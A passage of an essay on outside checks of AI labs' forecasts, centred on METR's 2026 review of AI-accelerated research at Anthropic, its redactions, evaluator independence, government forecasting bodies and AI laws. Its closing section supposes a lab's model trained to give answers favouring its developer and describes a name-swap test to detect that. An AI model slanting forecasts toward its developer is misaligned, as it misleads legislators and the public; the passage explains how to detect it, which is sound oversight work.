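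The table lists what each arrangement would need. Its entries are judgments.

| Arrangement | Access | Publication rights | Funding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reviewing the lab's forecast | Earlier drafts, the evidence and the lab's plans, as well as the final figure | The right to publish conclusions and to disclose what the lab removed | Donors or a levy on the industry, because a lab can withdraw a fee |
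| Making a rival forecast | The exact question and the lab's plans, but not its figure until the rival has registered one | The right to publish on a fixed date without the lab's approval | Anyone with no stake in the law |
| Moving the forecasters into a separate unit | The same files that executives see | A publication calendar that executives can't change | A budget fixed for several years |

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

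In 2026 Anthropic let the nonprofit evaluator METR examine how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The review mainly covered current progress, and it dealt with technology rather than politics. But it raised the same questions about access and publication that a review of the licensing forecast would.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time employees working inside Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) quotes METR as saying that it also saw forecasts of a future model's metrics. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that Anthropic could decline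 individual requests but gave more access than METR had expected. METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a speedup of 1.3 or 3 times. METR also guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, but that other factors had probably played a large role in late 2025.

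The public part of the evidence comes mostly from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). That interval accounts for uncertainty in each model's score but not for the choice of method. Under other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

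The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports METR's suggestions that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later growth, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

### What an outside reader can check

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic, which had the right to remove any non-public information from the report, removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR had negotiated the right to disclose redactions and say whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of what it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know that METR saw estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts, but not what these showed.

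In November, a committee of the British House of Commons asked Anthropic about the redactions. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, replied on December 4 that the redacted information was commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. White refused to give the committee the full report, but accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work." The concern about competitors is a good reason to keep the details out of a public report, but a weaker reason to stop a few legislators from reading them in confidence. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress subpoena the company.

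Readers can still test whether the published numbers are consistent with each other. Cotra (2026) does this in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and had not seen the unredacted report. Progress in AI comes from more computing power for training and from better algorithms. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration, so algorithms must have improved more than twice as fast for total progress to double. If each source had supplied half of the old progress, algorithms would now have to supply three times as much as before, or 2.5 times as much if they had supplied two-thirds.

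Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. In Cotra's simple model, labor and experiments matter equally, so speeding up algorithmic progress threefold without more experiments would require nine times as much labor. Cotra uses a range of four to nine times as much labor, then raises the guess to about ten because ideas get harder to find. In informal emoji polls, Anthropic's staff said on average that AI made them about 12 times faster.

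The agreement between 10 and 12 is weak support, because squaring magnifies any error in the starting figure. If progress had sped up by a factor of 1.4 instead of 2, and each source had supplied half of the old progress, algorithms would have to improve only 1.8 times as fast, and labor would have to rise by a factor of about 3.2. That is close to the median gain of fourfold that The Decoder reported from Anthropic's March survey of 130 employees. The models improved between March and October, so both surveys may be roughly right, but outsiders can't use them to choose between 1.4 and 2.

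Another check uses Anthropic's report that its developers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that if the new code was as good and as concise as the old, coding agents must have more than doubled researchers' effective output. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree, and Anthropic thinks the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

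Public benchmark scores are the easiest evidence to check, but they exclude the models Anthropic uses only internally. Mowshowitz thinks someone looking only at public models could argue progress had jumped once and then returned to its old pace. The internal models make that explanation much less plausible. Outsiders could test the internal models' scores if Anthropic later released those models.

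### The August risk report

METR also reviewed what Anthropic had told the public about the acceleration. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company said in its August risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. The private version was less certain, according to Brinsa. Its central estimate was a speedup of just under two times. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but still considered a figure above two plausible.

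In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold. METR calculated from the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. The public wording, "less than two," was accurate for that indicator, but it didn't show how close Anthropic was to a threshold in its own safety policy. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

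The lab could mislead readers in the same way about the licensing law. If its legislative team put the law's chance of passing at 49.7%, a statement that it "will probably not pass" would be true but tell legislators very little. A reviewer who had seen the estimate could object to the wording without publishing anything confidential.

In a review dated May 8, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey with a small sample and poorly framed questions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the February report depended heavily on non-public evidence, and that METR had not examined whether the company was right to leave that evidence out.

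### A threshold that Anthropic met by expectation

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI." As Cotra explains, the company meets this threshold if it observes or expects overall progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and if AI is a plausible cause. In a stock market filing the same week as METR's report, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thought METR's findings showed that the company had already met it.

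In an amended filing on November 10, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models.

METR's estimate doesn't settle whether Anthropic could have made the claim from observation. METR compared current progress with the average for March 2024 to October 2025, while the policy's baseline is the fastest sustained earlier rate. If that rate was 20% above METR's average, progress at 1.9 times the average would be only about 1.6 times the policy's baseline. METR also measured well-specified tasks, while the threshold concerns overall progress.

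Acting on expected progress makes sense for a safety policy, because a company that waits for proof may take precautions too late. But the threshold then depends on a forecast by the company that controls the outcome. Dario Amodei had called in September for AI companies to "pace the frontier." If Anthropic slows its research because it expects dangerous acceleration, the slowdown may make the forecast wrong. To judge the expectation fairly, outsiders would need to see the internal forecasts behind it and the pace of research they assumed. Anthropic redacted the details of the forecasts that METR saw.

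### How independent METR is

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists expertise and independence among an evaluator's requirements, and explains that independent evaluators should not hold shares in the company or depend on it financially. METR took no payment for the assessment, though Anthropic provided free access to its models, mostly for data analysis. METR is funded by donations, and in August it announced about $71 million in commitments from the previous six months, so it does not need Anthropic's money.

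METR's review needs Anthropic's permission. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argued in September that METR was too small and too close to the company, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it gave METR. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accounting firm with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit.

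The assessment supports part of this argument. Midway through, before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between work on safety and work on capabilities. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so METR had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work. METR also acknowledged that criticizing redactions could affect its future access.

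But METR did publicly criticize the company more than once. Its main finding also seems to have surprised its staff, who had not expected substantial acceleration, according to Mowshowitz. Reviewers who change their minds after seeing the evidence are more credible than those who confirm what they already believed. Gyges's objection about authority is harder to answer. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, but the company can remove its evaluators, which a bank can't do to its supervisors.

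Anthropic has since widened METR's access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported in October that six METR employees were working in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, though Anthropic could still require some redactions. A stronger agreement would list the checks in advance and require the company to publicly explain any cancellation.

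### Rival forecasts

Rival forecasters depend less on the lab's goodwill, but they may know too little. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, according to Mowshowitz. About six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5. Anthropic's figure was closer to METR's estimate of about 2, even though the company had more reason to exaggerate. One case doesn't show that insiders usually forecast better, but it is a reason not to assume that an outsider's lower figure is the unbiased one.

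Outsiders may also struggle to determine what they should forecast. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* examined Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI" and had to infer the term's meaning from several of the company's statements. One, from an essay by Amodei, describes an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and can do anything a person working through a computer can do. Two forecasters who agree about the technology could still give very different dates if one requires AI to surpass Nobel Prize winners in most relevant fields and the other requires only that it replace most remote workers.

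Rivals would need less secret information to forecast the licensing law. They could study the legislature as well as the lab can, and would mainly lack the lab's release date and lobbying plan. The lab could share both with several outside teams under a confidentiality agreement that still let them publish their probabilities.

### The Anthropic Institute

The Anthropic Institute, Anthropic's in-house research group, was already working on forecasts of AI progress when it launched. Its main advantage is access to information that only the builders of leading AI systems have. In the launch statement, Anthropic promised that the Institute would use this information and report candidly on what it learned. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* used previously unreported company data to argue that AI was already speeding up AI development.

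The Institute is less independent than its name might suggest. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, leads it as the company's head of public benefit, and it combines three of the company's existing research teams. In the launch statement, Anthropic forecast "far more dramatic progress" within two years, so anyone joining the forecasting effort knew what the company already believed. Anthropic also announced in the statement that it was expanding its public policy team and opening an office in Washington. The policy team is separate from the Institute, but its lobbyists could use any finding that helped their case.

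In its research agenda, Anthropic states that the Institute "will shape the decisions Anthropic makes." This influence makes the Institute's work more useful, but it also means its forecasts can affect the outcomes they predict. The Institute would therefore need to publish a separate forecast for each decision the company was considering.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic expects to draw on the Institute's work, can elect a majority of the company's board, so unwelcome forecasts could reach people with power over the executives. However, the Trust also helped develop the research agenda, so it isn't an outside reviewer. Neither the launch statement nor the agenda gives the Institute a protected budget or a right to publish against the company's wishes. The Trust could provide some protection by appointing the Institute's head and approving its budget for several years at a time,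 although the Institute would still be part of Anthropic.

### How governments separated their forecasters

Britain dealt with a similar conflict of interest by moving official forecasting out of the finance ministry, the Treasury. The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), created in 2010, makes the forecasts of the economy and public finances that the Treasury used to make. A 2011 law gives the OBR a right to the government information it reasonably needs. The chancellor, who heads the Treasury, chooses the OBR's leaders, but a parliamentary committee can veto their appointment or dismissal. The OBR still relies on the Treasury for funding and on government departments for much of its data and analysis.

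The UK's Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) has to assume that the government will carry out its current policies, and the law forbids it to examine alternatives. This keeps it out of political arguments, but a lab that copied the rule would learn only how likely the licensing law was to pass under its existing release plan. Executives deciding whether to delay the release would also need forecasts for the alternatives.

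Independent budget forecasters, often called fiscal councils, seem to reduce the optimism in many official forecasts. Jeffrey Frankel and Jesse Schreger found in 2013 that this optimism was smaller in euro countries where an independent institution supplied the budget forecasts. Roel Beetsma and colleagues reported in 2019 that countries with fiscal councils tended to have more accurate and less optimistic forecasts. Governments that already wanted honest budgets may have been more willing to create a council, so these comparisons probably overstate the effect.

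Forecasters with no motive to mislead can still make mistakes. The UK's Office for Budget Responsibility repeatedly predicted a recovery in productivity growth that did not come. An independent unit at a lab could be just as wrong about what a legislature will do.

After inflation rose far more than the Bank of England had predicted, the Bank kept its forecasters and asked Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman, to examine its forecasting. His review, published in April 2024, found that the Bank's forecasts had become less accurate, but that other central banks and forecasters had made similar errors. It also found outdated software and poorly maintained models. Outsiders could have measured the forecast errors, but finding the problems with software and models required access to the Bank's staff and systems.

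Bernanke recommended that the Bank publish alternative scenarios and drop its fan charts, which show shaded bands of probability around a central forecast. In 2025 the Bank began to use scenarios more prominently in its reports, and that November it started publishing an explanation from each member of the committee that sets interest rates. The Bank chose both the reviewer and the timing, so this kind of review works best for an institution that already wants to know what is wrong. A lab could commit in advance to a similar review every two years, regardless of its forecasts.

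### What the law requires

No major AI law requires a lab to forecast how society will react to its products. The closest provision is in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that accept its safety chapter agree to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier of risk their models have already reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and companies must justify it and state their assumptions. They send these estimates to the EU's AI Office but may have to publish only a summary, so outsiders may never see them.

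California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large AI developers to publish their safety frameworks and report how much they used outside evaluators, but it doesn't require them to use any. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, except statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. That exception protects honest forecasts that turn out wrong, but it would also make it hard to punish a carefully worded understatement, such as telling the public that a figure of 1.97 is "less than two."

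US securities law may put more pressure on a lab that is selling shares. A 1995 law protects many companies from private lawsuits over their forecasts if they label the forecasts as such and warn investors what could go wrong. The protection doesn't cover initial public offerings, so investors who buy shares in one can sue over a misleading forecast in the filing, though courts still consider the warnings that came with it. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that even a sincere opinion can mislead investors if the company leaves out important facts about its basis.

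A company going public must describe its main risks, which could easily include a licensing law, but it doesn't have to say how likely they are. If the invented lab filed to sell shares, its lawyers would probably prefer a warning that new laws "could harm our business," which nobody could score, to a forecast of 30%. The threat of a lawsuit discourages misleading forecasts, but it also gives a company a reason to publish none.

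### AI forecasters as reviewers

AI forecasters could provide an outside check at far lower cost than a panel of experts. A journalist could give the licensing question to several models every morning. The models forecast ordinary questions well, but if they can search the web, they will find the lab's published forecast of 30% and may copy it. The journalist should collect their answers before the lab publishes, or limit their searches to pages from before then.

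Answers from different models may be less independent than they look, even when none are copied. Developers train their models on much of the same text, so the models tend to make similar mistakes. If five equally accurate models had errors with a pairwise correlation of 0.6, averaging their forecasts would be about as reliable as averaging 1.5 independent forecasts of the same accuracy. Asking one model five times would usually add even less.

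If the lab under review built the model, it could also have trained the model to give reassuring answers about regulation, either deliberately or by accident, if the training rewarded caution about the company's affairs. Researchers already use labs' models to check claims about those labs. Kwa disclosed that Claude, Anthropic's own model, had checked the mathematics in the estimate of how much coding agents had helped Anthropic's researchers, and that no second person had. The risk is small for arithmetic because anyone can repeat the calculation, but nobody can check the probability of a licensing law that way.

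Outsiders can test whether a model's forecasts favor its developer by replacing every company name in the question with an invented one. Suppose a lab's model forecasts a 30% chance that a law regulating AI developers will pass, while models from four other developers average 46%. If the lab's model forecasts 41% with the invented names and the other forecasts don't change, its developer's name probably accounted for 11 points of the 16-point gap. The test would miss a general bias against regulation, which all the models might share because the law would cover all their developers.

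The tester should include an open-weight model and keep a fixed copy, so that the developer can't alter it after the lab publishes a forecast. The lab can run the same models itself before publishing, but someone else should choose the models and write the questions. Otherwise the lab could try 20 versions of the test and publish only the one that agreed with its own 30% forecast.
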